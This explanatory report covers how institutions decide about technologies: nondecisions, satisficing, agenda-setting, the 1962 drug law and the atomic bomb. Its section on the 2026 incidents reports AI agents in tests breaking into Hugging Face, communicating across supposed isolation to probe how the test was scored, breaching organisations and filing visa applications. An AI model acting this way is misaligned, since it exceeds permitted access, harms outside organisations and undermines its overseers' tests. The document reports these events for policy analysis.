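# How institutions make decisions about advanced technologies, and where those decisions can be changed

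## What an institutional decision is and what leverage over it means

Institutional decision-making is the process by which organised bodies, such as ministries, regulators, legislatures and companies, choose what to do. For a powerful technology, the choices include whether to fund, build, release, restrict or stop it. The study of these choices draws on political science, economics and psychology, and most of its basic ideas predate the technologies people now apply them to. It is also of practical use, because someone who wants to influence a decision has limited time and money and needs to know where in the process they could make a difference.

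In this report, an *institution* is a formally organised body with authority to make decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration is one, since it can keep a new medicine off the market, but "the AI industry" is not, because nobody has authority to decide on its behalf. A *decision point* is a moment when an identifiable person or body can choose between courses of action, such as the meeting at which a company's executives approve or postpone a launch. A rise in public worry about AI may lead to decision points, but it is not one itself.

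The *status quo* is whatever continues if nobody decides anything, and it varies between technologies. A new medicine stays off the American market until the regulator approves it, whereas a company may release most software unless somebody stops it.

People who make decisions usually leave the work to others. A *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, who has their own information and interests. When a legislature tells an aviation regulator to keep drones away from airports, the legislature is the principal and the regulator is the agent. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) explained why so much delegation is open-ended. An employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which they are, so both gain by leaving the matter open. But employees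 accept orders only within a certain zone. An engineer may not care which of two AI models she tests this week, but care very much if her manager tells her to skip the test. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) describes society's means of controlling corporations, armies and parties as a patchwork that periodically fails, and treats the control of advanced AI systems as a similar problem.

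*Leverage* is how much a given amount of effort changes the expected outcome, compared with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the effort. For example, changing a technical standard for car charging plugs may take an afternoon of writing comments while the committee is still drafting it. Once manufacturers have built factories around the standard, the same change may take years of work.

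### Outcomes that nobody chose

Definitions that treat every decision as a choice leave out many outcomes that nobody chose. Suppose a city's contract for face-recognition cameras renews every January unless an official cancels it, and no official does. A company may give its safety staff until Friday to object to a product launch, and the launch goes ahead because the one person who would have objected is on leave. Officials at a ministry may spend months comparing software suppliers without anyone asking whether the ministry should buy the software at all. These outcomes are as real as if a minister had approved them, but an investigator won't find anyone who chose them.

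Political scientists have paid the most attention to the question that nobody asks. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, define a decision as a choice among alternative modes of action. They add that a decision about other people needs a response from them, so an order that everyone ignores is not a decision. In their account, a nondecision-making situation exists when a community's dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or instruments of force prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding not to act, since a committee that debates a ban and votes it down has made a decision.

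Their example comes from a sociological study of a small town, called Springdale in the study. The school administrators there had serious complaints, but they decided to say nothing because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody else made any decision about the complaints.

It is hard to study an event that did not occur. An older approach, which the textbook from SLCC Pressbooks associates with the political scientist Robert Dahl, looks at who wins open contests, such as a vote in Congress to override a president's veto. The textbook says this makes analysis easier but draws attention to the obvious. Bachrach and Baratz argue that although the nondecision may be invisible, researchers can observe the suppressed complaint and the customs that suppress it. This works for Springdale,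 where fieldworkers had found out what the administrators thought. It works less well where nobody has put the complaint into words, since silence can also mean that people are content. A claim that some question about a technology "was kept off the table" needs evidence that somebody wanted to raise it and that something identifiable stood in the way.

Defaults are easier to find and sometimes easy to change. For example, if the camera contract lapsed each January unless an official renewed it, the same inattention would end the programme.

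### Good enough, from a short list

When a question does reach somebody, that person seldom decides it the way the classical theory of rational choice prescribes. The theory requires that people know every alternative, can work out what follows from each, are certain how they will value the results, and have a consistent scale for comparing them. Simon used the term *bounded rationality* for the ways people decide without these things.

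Simon first ran into the problem in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department jointly ran the playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree about the programme's aims and not to be competing for territory, yet they argued continually about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. The method in economics textbooks was to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody had a way to measure that. The public works head saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while his school board counterpart saw it as a place where children played together with adult help. Each judged spending by a smaller goal that he could connect to his own work, a habit Simon calls subgoal identification.

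Simon and his colleague Dearborn later found the same habit in business executives who had read one written case about a company. Most of the sales and accounting executives thought the company had a sales problem, while the manufacturing executives thought it had a problem of internal organisation. This is a small piece of evidence, drawn from data that happened to be available, but it is directly relevant to technology decisions, because a security team and a marketing team can see different problems in the same test results.

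Simon's positive theory has two parts, search and *satisficing*. People have to search for options because they don't start with a list of them. They satisfice by choosing the first option they find that meets their aspiration level, a rough idea of how good an option ought to be. This level rises as people learn that good options are plentiful and falls as they learn that they are scarce.

In an invented example, three launch plans for a product are worth 6, 9 and 7 on some scale of overall merit, and the executives will accept anything worth 5 or more. A perfect optimiser would pick the 9 whatever order the plans arrived in, but these satisficing executives pick whichever plan they see first. If they insisted on at least 8, they would keep looking until they came to the 9. An adviser with no authority over the decision can therefore change it by putting a better option in front of the executives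 early or by persuading them to expect more. Information offers similar leverage, because organisations cope with complexity by dividing a problem among specialists, and the person at the top then depends on what the specialists report.

Economists, most famously Milton Friedman, have objected that none of this matters so long as the classical theory predicts markets well enough. Simon answers that the market evidence does not favour the classical theory, because demand curves would slope downwards under many rules of choice, including quite irrational ones. A simpler answer here is that a theory that is right only about averages is little help to anyone trying to affect one launch or one licence. Simon was reviewing his own theory, however, and he conceded that field studies of real decisions were few, slow and expensive, and that access was hard to get.

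### One release, from first worry to withdrawal

A decision can usefully be divided into stages: attention, advice, bargaining, authorisation, implementation and reversal. For example, an invented company, Larkfield, has trained a language model and plans to release it on 1 June. In April a tester notices that the model is far better than its predecessor at finding exploitable faults in other people's software.

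*Attention* comes first. The tester writes to her manager, who has forty other messages. The issue reaches the release committee's May meeting only because one member happens to ask how testing is going. If he had not asked, Larkfield would have released the model on schedule without anyone deciding to accept the risk.

At the *advice* stage, the head of safety writes two pages for the committee. He offers two options, releasing on schedule or delaying by three months. He also estimates the danger, based on two weeks of tests. A colleague who reads the draft suggests a third option, releasing in June to a few hundred vetted customers and later to everyone else, and the head of safety adds it.

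Then people *bargain*. The sales director has promised June to a large customer, the security team wants the delay, and the finance director wants the revenue this quarter. They settle on the restricted release, with the large customer on the vetted list. It was nobody's first choice. (The political scientist Graham Allison built one of his models of government around bargains of this kind.)

*Authorisation* takes four minutes. The chief executive receives and signs a single proposal that every department has already accepted. Most outsiders would call this step the decision.

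The vetted release changes during *implementation*. Larkfield gives the vetting to three people, who receive 900 applications and soon begin to approve anyone with a company email address. The chief executive still believes that she restricted the release, and formally she did. *The Policy Implementation Process*, a political science paper, treats this stage as a separate subject because explaining why officials chose a policy does not explain what resulted from it.

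In August a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and Larkfield faces a question of *reversal*, whether to withdraw the model. The model runs on Larkfield's own servers, so the company can cut off access the same afternoon. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people would hold copies that it could not recall. Withdrawal is still harder in August than a delay would have been in May, because several hundred customers have built products on the model and will fight to keep it, so the bargaining starts again. Real decisions often return to an earlier stage like this, or skip one, so the list of stages is best used as a set of places to look for leverage.

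### Power, pivotal votes and leverage

Only the chief executive could sign the Larkfield decision, but she may not have controlled it, because a person can hold the instruments of power without having power. Bachrach and Baratz define power as a relation between people. A has power over B when the two want different things and B complies for fear of losing something that matters more to B than what resistance would gain. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man to halt, and the man obeys only because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries. He would have halted had the sentry been unarmed, so the gun made no difference. If a second man runs for the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force but failed to exercise power, because the man did not obey.

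They also use a warning from the political scientist Carl Friedrich, the rule of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only bills that most members already like will see them all pass, but we can't infer anything about his power over Congress from that. The Larkfield committee's record may look just as impressive if its members never send up anything the chief executive would refuse. Her preferences would then shape their proposals before she comments on them.

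A person is *pivotal* in a given case if a different choice by that person would have changed the outcome. Suppose the release committee has five members and decides by majority. One member's vote changes the result only if the other four split two against two. The chance of that depends on how the other four are likely to vote, even though the member's own seat and vote stay the same. If the four vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, the chance is 6 in 16, or 37.5 per cent. If each is instead 90 per cent likely to favour release, the chance is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or just under 5 per cent.

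Leverage also depends on how much effort it takes to influence a decision. It might take months to win over a pivotal committee member, and an outsider might never get a meeting with the chief executive. The colleague who suggested the vetted release had no vote and no way to threaten anyone, yet he changed what the company did in perhaps ten minutes. But if the head of safety would have thought of the same option the next morning, those ten minutes achieved nothing. The careless vetting also made the option worth less than it had seemed in May. The systems analyst Donella Meadows drew up a well-known ranking of leverage points for systems in general, but the leverage someone has over a particular decision also depends on facts such as how much effort the change takes, whether it would have happened anyway, and how well it is carried out.

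### Describing a process and judging it

Nothing so far settles whether Larkfield decided *well*. In his lecture slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe separates description from evaluation by defining governance in two ways. Descriptively, governance is the processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Normatively, it is a good set of those processes, usually meaning that they are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. In his handbook chapter, he applies the same distinction to how people build and deploy AI, and adds "safe" to the list. He also stresses that governance covers much more than the acts of governments, so it includes a company's release committee as well as a parliament.

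In the slides, the good qualities belong to the processes, while the chapter's aspiration is for policies, norms, laws and institutions to promote good *decisions*. The difference matters for judging cases because how carefully a committee works does not fully determine whether the product it approves does harm. The break-in at the hospital does not by itself show that Larkfield's executives reasoned badly in May. The vetting by email address was bad practice whether or not anyone misused the model.

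The good qualities can also conflict. If the tester had given her results to a newspaper after getting no answer from her manager, and public anger had forced Larkfield to cancel the launch, the hospital would have avoided harm from this model. But a single employee, relying on two weeks of tests, would have overridden the people whose job it was to decide. People may disagree about whether that is good governance, depending on whether they care more about effectiveness or legitimacy, and Dafoe's definitions do not provide a way to weigh the two.

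## How a technology gets onto the agenda

At Larkfield, the invented company in the previous section, a tester's warning reached the release committee only because one member happened to ask about testing. Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale because ministers and legislators hear about far more problems than they have time to work on. The *agenda* is the set of issues they are seriously considering at a given time. A technology that isn't on the agenda remains subject to whatever rules already exist.

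### Problems and solutions that meet by chance

Much of the research on agendas goes back to *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), a paper about universities. It describes "organised anarchies", organisations whose members disagree about what they want, don't fully understand how their own organisation works, and take part in its decisions only some of the time. The three had watched a university search for a dean in which the committee chose none of the candidates and its own head got the job.

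"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" describes problems, solutions and people arriving independently at a choice an organisation has to make, such as a budget or an appointment. A solution can be older than the problem it ends up solving, as when a firm that sells scheduling software looks for a hospital with scheduling trouble. The paper compares the choice to a garbage can into which people throw whatever they have with them. The result depends on what they throw in and how soon someone empties the can.

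Cohen and his colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision-makers. Each problem attached to a choice adds to the effort needed to settle it, and the choice goes through once the people present have put in enough effort. Suppose a committee has to approve a software contract, and people have raised worries about its cost, its privacy terms and its effect on jobs. Each worry takes two units of effort to settle, and the committee manages one unit per meeting, so it needs six meetings. If the worries about privacy and jobs move to another committee after the second meeting, the first committee has already put in enough effort to approve the contract, and it signs without dealing with either. Cohen and his colleagues call this *flight*. If the contract had come up before anyone raised a worry, the committee would have signed it at once, which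 the researchers call *oversight*. In the simulation, most decisions happened in one of these two ways and did not solve the problems. This result follows from the program's assumptions, so it shows what could happen in a real organisation, but not how often it does.

The political scientist John Kingdon applied the idea to the US federal government. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. His version, the *multiple streams* account, has three streams that run mostly separately:

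- **Problems.** Officials notice a problem through statistics, through complaints about existing programmes, or through a *focusing event* such as a plane crash. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defines a focusing event as a sudden and rare event that does harm or warns of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at roughly the same time.
- **Proposals.** Civil servants, academics, congressional staff and lobbyists draft ideas and rework them for years. An idea is more likely to survive if it looks workable and affordable and suits the values of the specialists.
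- **Politics.** Elections, changes of government, pressure from organised groups and the public mood all affect what politicians are willing to do.

A *policy window* is a short period in which an issue, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Some windows are predictable, such as the months before a law expires. During a window, *policy entrepreneurs*, people who put their own time, money or reputation behind a proposal, try to attach it to whatever problem is getting attention. Kingdon's example is urban public transport, where supporters promoted much the same trains as an answer to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and then to the energy shortage.

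If Kingdon is right, someone who starts drafting a proposal after a disaster is usually too late, and much of the chance to influence a decision comes from having a proposal ready beforehand. But most proposals never get a policy window, so preparing one in advance is a gamble. Kingdon also warned that a disaster rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and usually strengthens a worry that people already have.

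### Long quiet periods and sudden jumps

Kingdon explains how a single issue reaches the agenda. Baumgartner and Jones (1993), in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, studied policy over decades and found long periods of near-stability broken by bursts of rapid change, a pattern they called *punctuated equilibrium*, after the term in evolutionary biology. During the quiet periods, a small group of specialists, firms and friendly legislators runs a policy area, helped by a good public image. Change comes when critics damage that image or take the issue to another body, such as a court or a different committee. Attention then grows because each politician who takes up the issue gives others a reason to do so.

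One of their main cases is American nuclear power. In the 1950s a single regulator, a single congressional committee and the industry together controlled nuclear policy. By the 1970s critics were challenging it in licensing hearings, the courts and other committees, and press coverage had turned against it. Utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Someone who knew only about the accident could easily think it caused a change that was already well under way.

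Researchers can measure this pattern in budgets. If officials adjusted spending steadily as news came in, each year's change would be the sum of many small influences, and the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. Real budgets have more tiny changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would, and fewer in between. The usual measure is *kurtosis*, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

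For example, suppose that out of 100 items in a budget, 96 stay the same, two grow by 50 per cent and two shrink by 50 per cent. The variance is 4 × 50² ÷ 100 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10 per cent. The average fourth power is 4 × 50⁴ ÷ 100 = 250,000, and dividing this by 100² gives a kurtosis of 25. Four of the 100 items change by 50 per cent or more, whereas on a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a change that large would happen about once in 1.7 million cases.

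*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found the same general shape in budgets from several countries. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) found that this shape is more pronounced where decisions are harder to make, and so more pronounced in budgets than in election results. This fits the idea that obstacles hold change back until pressure overcomes them. But it is impossible to tell from the curve which item will jump next or why. Small programmes also inflate the number of large percentage changes, because a trivial sum can double their budgets.

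### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The best-known case of a disaster leading to regulation of a technology is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and around 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, Merrell applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety evidence was inadequate. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she had to keep objecting and asking for more evidence. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, and it never went on general sale in America.

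A drug bill existed long before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, and his main concern was prices. His bill of April 1961 would have required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. Fellow senators removed the patent provisions, and in June 1962 officials and senators agreed on a weaker text at a meeting Kefauver had not been told about.

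On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article about Kelsey. Kefauver's staff, who had steered Mintz towards the story, are a clear example of policy entrepreneurs. Both houses of Congress then passed a stronger bill with no votes against, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

The disaster shaped the new law. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors for loosely supervised trials, and the law gave the FDA more control over such trials and generally required doctors to get patients' consent. It also ended automatic approval, which had forced Kelsey to keep objecting, and kept a drug off the market until the FDA approved it.

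Congress did not restore Kefauver's price controls, the original purpose of his bill. The best-known part of the law, the requirement to prove that a drug works, had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market using the safety rules of 1938. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA staff were already considering effectiveness during the 1950s. Without thalidomide, some version of the rule might have arrived anyway, but more slowly and with weaker legal backing. The disaster seems to have saved a bill that was in trouble and led Congress to add the parts about trials.

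### The incidents of 2026

People often expect AI to follow this path, with a major accident leading to serious rules. Events in the summer of 2026 tested that expectation.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. (An AI agent here is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own, not the agent of a principal.) OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities, and its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traced the attack to them. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of this activity seems to have been aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

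Anthropic later disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*), and it disclosed a fourth case in September. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after revealing that its agents had probed US government websites.

Washington already had plenty of proposals to choose from, some of which had failed. Utah's legislators had considered a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration published its own framework for federal legislation in March. The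 White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists children, creators and free speech among the framework's topics, but not the control of dangerous models.

Three more proposals arrived in the first week of June:

- President Trump signed an executive order that led to a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Officials finished it by the deadline of 1 August, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, but major AI companies had not seen the details before a White House briefing.
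- OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation, which would have written recent and pending state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.
- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required audits of leading AI developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

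On 23 July, ten days after the break-in ended, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their June draft shows that they were already working on federal rules, so the bill was not just a quick response to the break-in.

### What the government decided

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI the same day.) According to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

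1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". For now they are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, may be a more practical threat. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is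 an Innovative Solution* suggests that it could punish a company for breaking a public promise, but only after the company had broken it.

Kingdon's account fits the content of the accord fairly well. The June draft bill had included outside audits, and officials adopted the idea without making it a legal duty. This suited an administration that had fought Utah's bill and whose vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The incidents probably influenced the accord too. The companies promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects with the cases disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

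It is harder to say whether the accord would have happened without the incidents. The government was already working on voluntary reviews in June, and company leaders had been calling for slower development. The hacking clause is the best evidence of a direct effect, much as the rules on drug trials were in 1962.

A smaller incident in October had a more traceable effect. An Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, which prompted the government's new Super Intelligence Force to tell companies to report and fix such behaviour at once, according to Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force still did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

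The accord was given deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies. Reuters' account of the White House statement, published by CNA as *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, lists two. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others. A company could meet every deadline with an undemanding auditor, so meeting them will show that the structure exists but very little about whether it works.

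### Did the accidents produce regulation?

By early December 2026 they had not produced a binding federal law on frontier models. The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, slightly sooner than the drug law followed the *Post* article, but Congress passed the drug law and the FDA could enforce it. Several things could explain the different outcomes. Kefauver's bill had been through years of hearings, and Kennedy wanted a law. Congress could give new powers to an agency that already approved drugs, while no federal agency licenses AI models. Photographs of injured children also moved the public in a way that an intrusion into a company's computers probably could not. Two cases are too few to show how much each one mattered.

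Like Washington, Canada turned to voluntary promises. It signed a separate declaration with five other governments and ten AI companies, in which the companies agreed to some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it. Connecticut, by contrast, regulated AI without a disaster to prompt it. Its legislature had passed a broad AI law by early May, two months before the breach, and the governor signed it despite objections from a technology trade group, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

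The politics then changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result does not show how voters judged the July breach. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, which many people oppose because of their demand for power and water. Public attention to AI can easily focus on a different problem from the one that concerns safety researchers.

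Sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would allow stricter state laws to remain in force. The July version would have blocked new state rules on audits, incident reporting and the disclosure of risks. The timing suggests that the election influenced the bill more than the breach did, although she may have had other reasons. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Obernolte still hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Republicans who want a lighter federal law have until that date to pass one, while Democrats who want a stronger law have less to lose by waiting.

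### Can the multiple streams account be wrong?

The story of 2026 fits Kingdon's account, but the opposite outcome would have fit it too. Congress didn't pass a strict law in August, so one can say that the politics weren't ready, but if it had, one could have said that the three streams had met. Critics such as the political scientist Paul Sabatier have long complained that the account lacks clear hypotheses, so that almost any outcome can be made to fit it afterwards. *A River Runs Through It* (Jones, Peterson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 311 articles that used the account and found that researchers applied its concepts inconsistently, which makes their results hard to combine.

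Its defenders have responded by making testable claims. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the Three Streams*, separate the window for getting an issue onto the agenda from the later window for passing a law, and list conditions that should make success more likely in each. For example, a proposal should be more likely to become law if the government backing it doesn't need the consent of other veto players, and if voters care strongly about the problem. Researchers can check these claims across many issues, including ones where nothing happened.

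Birkland compared different kinds of disaster and found that earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers with proposals to promote. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and the hearings after them dealt mostly with relief. This comparison supports the claim that prepared proposals matter, without relying on famous disasters chosen because they led to famous laws. However, it covers only a few kinds of hazard, which also differ in other ways.

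The veto-player claim fits 2026, since the accord needed only the agreement of its signers, while a law needs both houses of Congress and normally the president. That fit is weak evidence, though, because the claim was chosen after the result was known. 2027 will be a fairer test because one condition favors a law and the other doesn't. Voters say they care about AI, which should help a bill, but Democrats will control Congress while a Republican president can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's lawyers see support in both parties for rules on frontier models but still call the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The theory has no agreed weights for the two conditions, so it can't yet predict the outcome much better than the lawyers can.

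## What decision-makers are told and when evidence changes their choice

Decision-makers depend on others to tell them what is possible, what it would cost and how certain those answers are. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a small committee after hearing about the atomic bomb in 1939, and began the effort that became the Manhattan Project after hearing about it again in 1941.

### Roosevelt and the atomic bomb

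The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the first message with help from colleagues, and Albert Einstein signed it in August 1939. Einstein told President Roosevelt that physicists would probably soon achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, which might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He thought a single bomb carried by boat could destroy a port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked Roosevelt to choose someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help find money for experiments. Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's standards laboratory. The committee began by granting $6,000 for experimental materials.

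In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in March 1940 that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The government gave the question to a committee code-named MAUD. By July 1941 the committee had made a more careful estimate that about 25 pounds (11 kg) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant to produce the uranium-235 would cost about £5 million and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

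Briggs received the British papers and locked them in his safe without showing them to his committee. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he visited the United States in late August, and he urged one American scientist after another to take the work seriously. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's new office for military research, was also following the British findings, and he took them to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and how much it would cost, but kept the decision to build one for himself. Roosevelt approved the industrial programme in stages during 1942.

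Historians disagree about how much each document mattered. In *The New World* (1962), the official American history, Hewlett and Anderson credit the MAUD report with giving Bush and his colleague James Conant what they had been waiting for, a reasonable chance of a weapon that would be useful in the current war. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought that without the MAUD committee the war might have ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb. Stanley Goldberg, in *Inventing a Climate of Opinion* (1992), gives more weight to Bush's manoeuvring. Einstein's letter brought government money to the graphite experiments that led to the first reactor, but sceptics such as the historian Alex Wellerstein doubt that the bomb would have come much later without it. The letter may even have delayed the work by leaving it with a cautious committee for two years.

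These events don't show that a concrete estimate persuades where a vague warning doesn't, because much else had changed by October 1941. Germany had conquered France and invaded the Soviet Union, American scientists had discovered plutonium, and Roosevelt had a science adviser he trusted. Briggs and Bush, the two Americans who knew of the British findings that summer, make a better comparison. Both had an equally concrete estimate, but Briggs put it in a safe and Bush took it to the president.

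### Getting a legislator to click

A historical case can't show what would have happened if the president had received a different message, so researchers have run field experiments, which are randomised trials on decision-makers in their ordinary work. These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Attention* is whether a decision-maker opens, reads or listens to the information. *Belief* is whether it changes what they think is true. *Adoption* is whether their institution then does something different. A minister can read a report without believing it, or believe it but lack the staff to act on it.

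The best-known experiment on AI policy measured whether US state legislative offices paid attention to emails from an AI think tank. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with the think tank to email more than 7,300 offices in late 2021. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link in the email, or registered for or attended a webinar.

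Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers treat the two as equally effective, and they found no difference between the ethical and economic emails. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, so this outreach works least well on the legislatures with the fewest other sources of advice. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more.

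The result is useful to anyone deciding how to write to a legislator, but a click takes almost no effort, and the experiment doesn't show whether the legislators learned anything from the fact sheets or voted differently. It also ran about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when most of them had heard little about AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) later studied how AI policy in the states became partisan after at first appearing bipartisan. A legislator who already has a party position on AI may react quite differently to the same email.

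### What officials do with a result

Belief is harder to study because researchers need a standard for how far an official *should* move. The usual standard comes from Bayesian statistics. In the simplest case,

new belief = old belief + *k* × (study result − old belief)

where *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. The variance measures uncertainty, so *k* is close to 1 when the study is much more precise than what the official knew before, and close to 0 when it is much less precise.

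Suppose an official expects a tutoring programme to raise test scores by 3 points, with a variance of 4. A study then finds a gain of 8 points. If the study's variance is 1, *k*, the weight on the study's result, is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the official should expect a gain of 7 points. If the study is small and its variance is 16, *k* is only 0.2 and the new estimate should be 4 points. An official who ignores precision might move halfway in both cases and expect 5.5 points, which gives the precise study too little weight and the imprecise one too much.

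Real officials make roughly this mistake. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development programme, then did so again after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied both the results and the width of their confidence intervals. Participants paid too little attention to the intervals and changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. Participants also ended up overconfident, with a range of likely effects 31 per cent narrower than it should have been.

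The officials were initially more optimistic about the programmes than the researchers, and more confident, although they knew less about them. But both groups showed similar biases when they saw new results, so replacing officials with researchers would not obviously fix the problem. Participants responded a little more sensibly to the precision of results when Vivalt and Coville gave them the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. The study's main weakness is its sample. At the main workshops, only 162 of 526 eligible people completed the survey, and everyone there had come to learn about evaluating programmes, so they were probably more interested in evidence than most officials.

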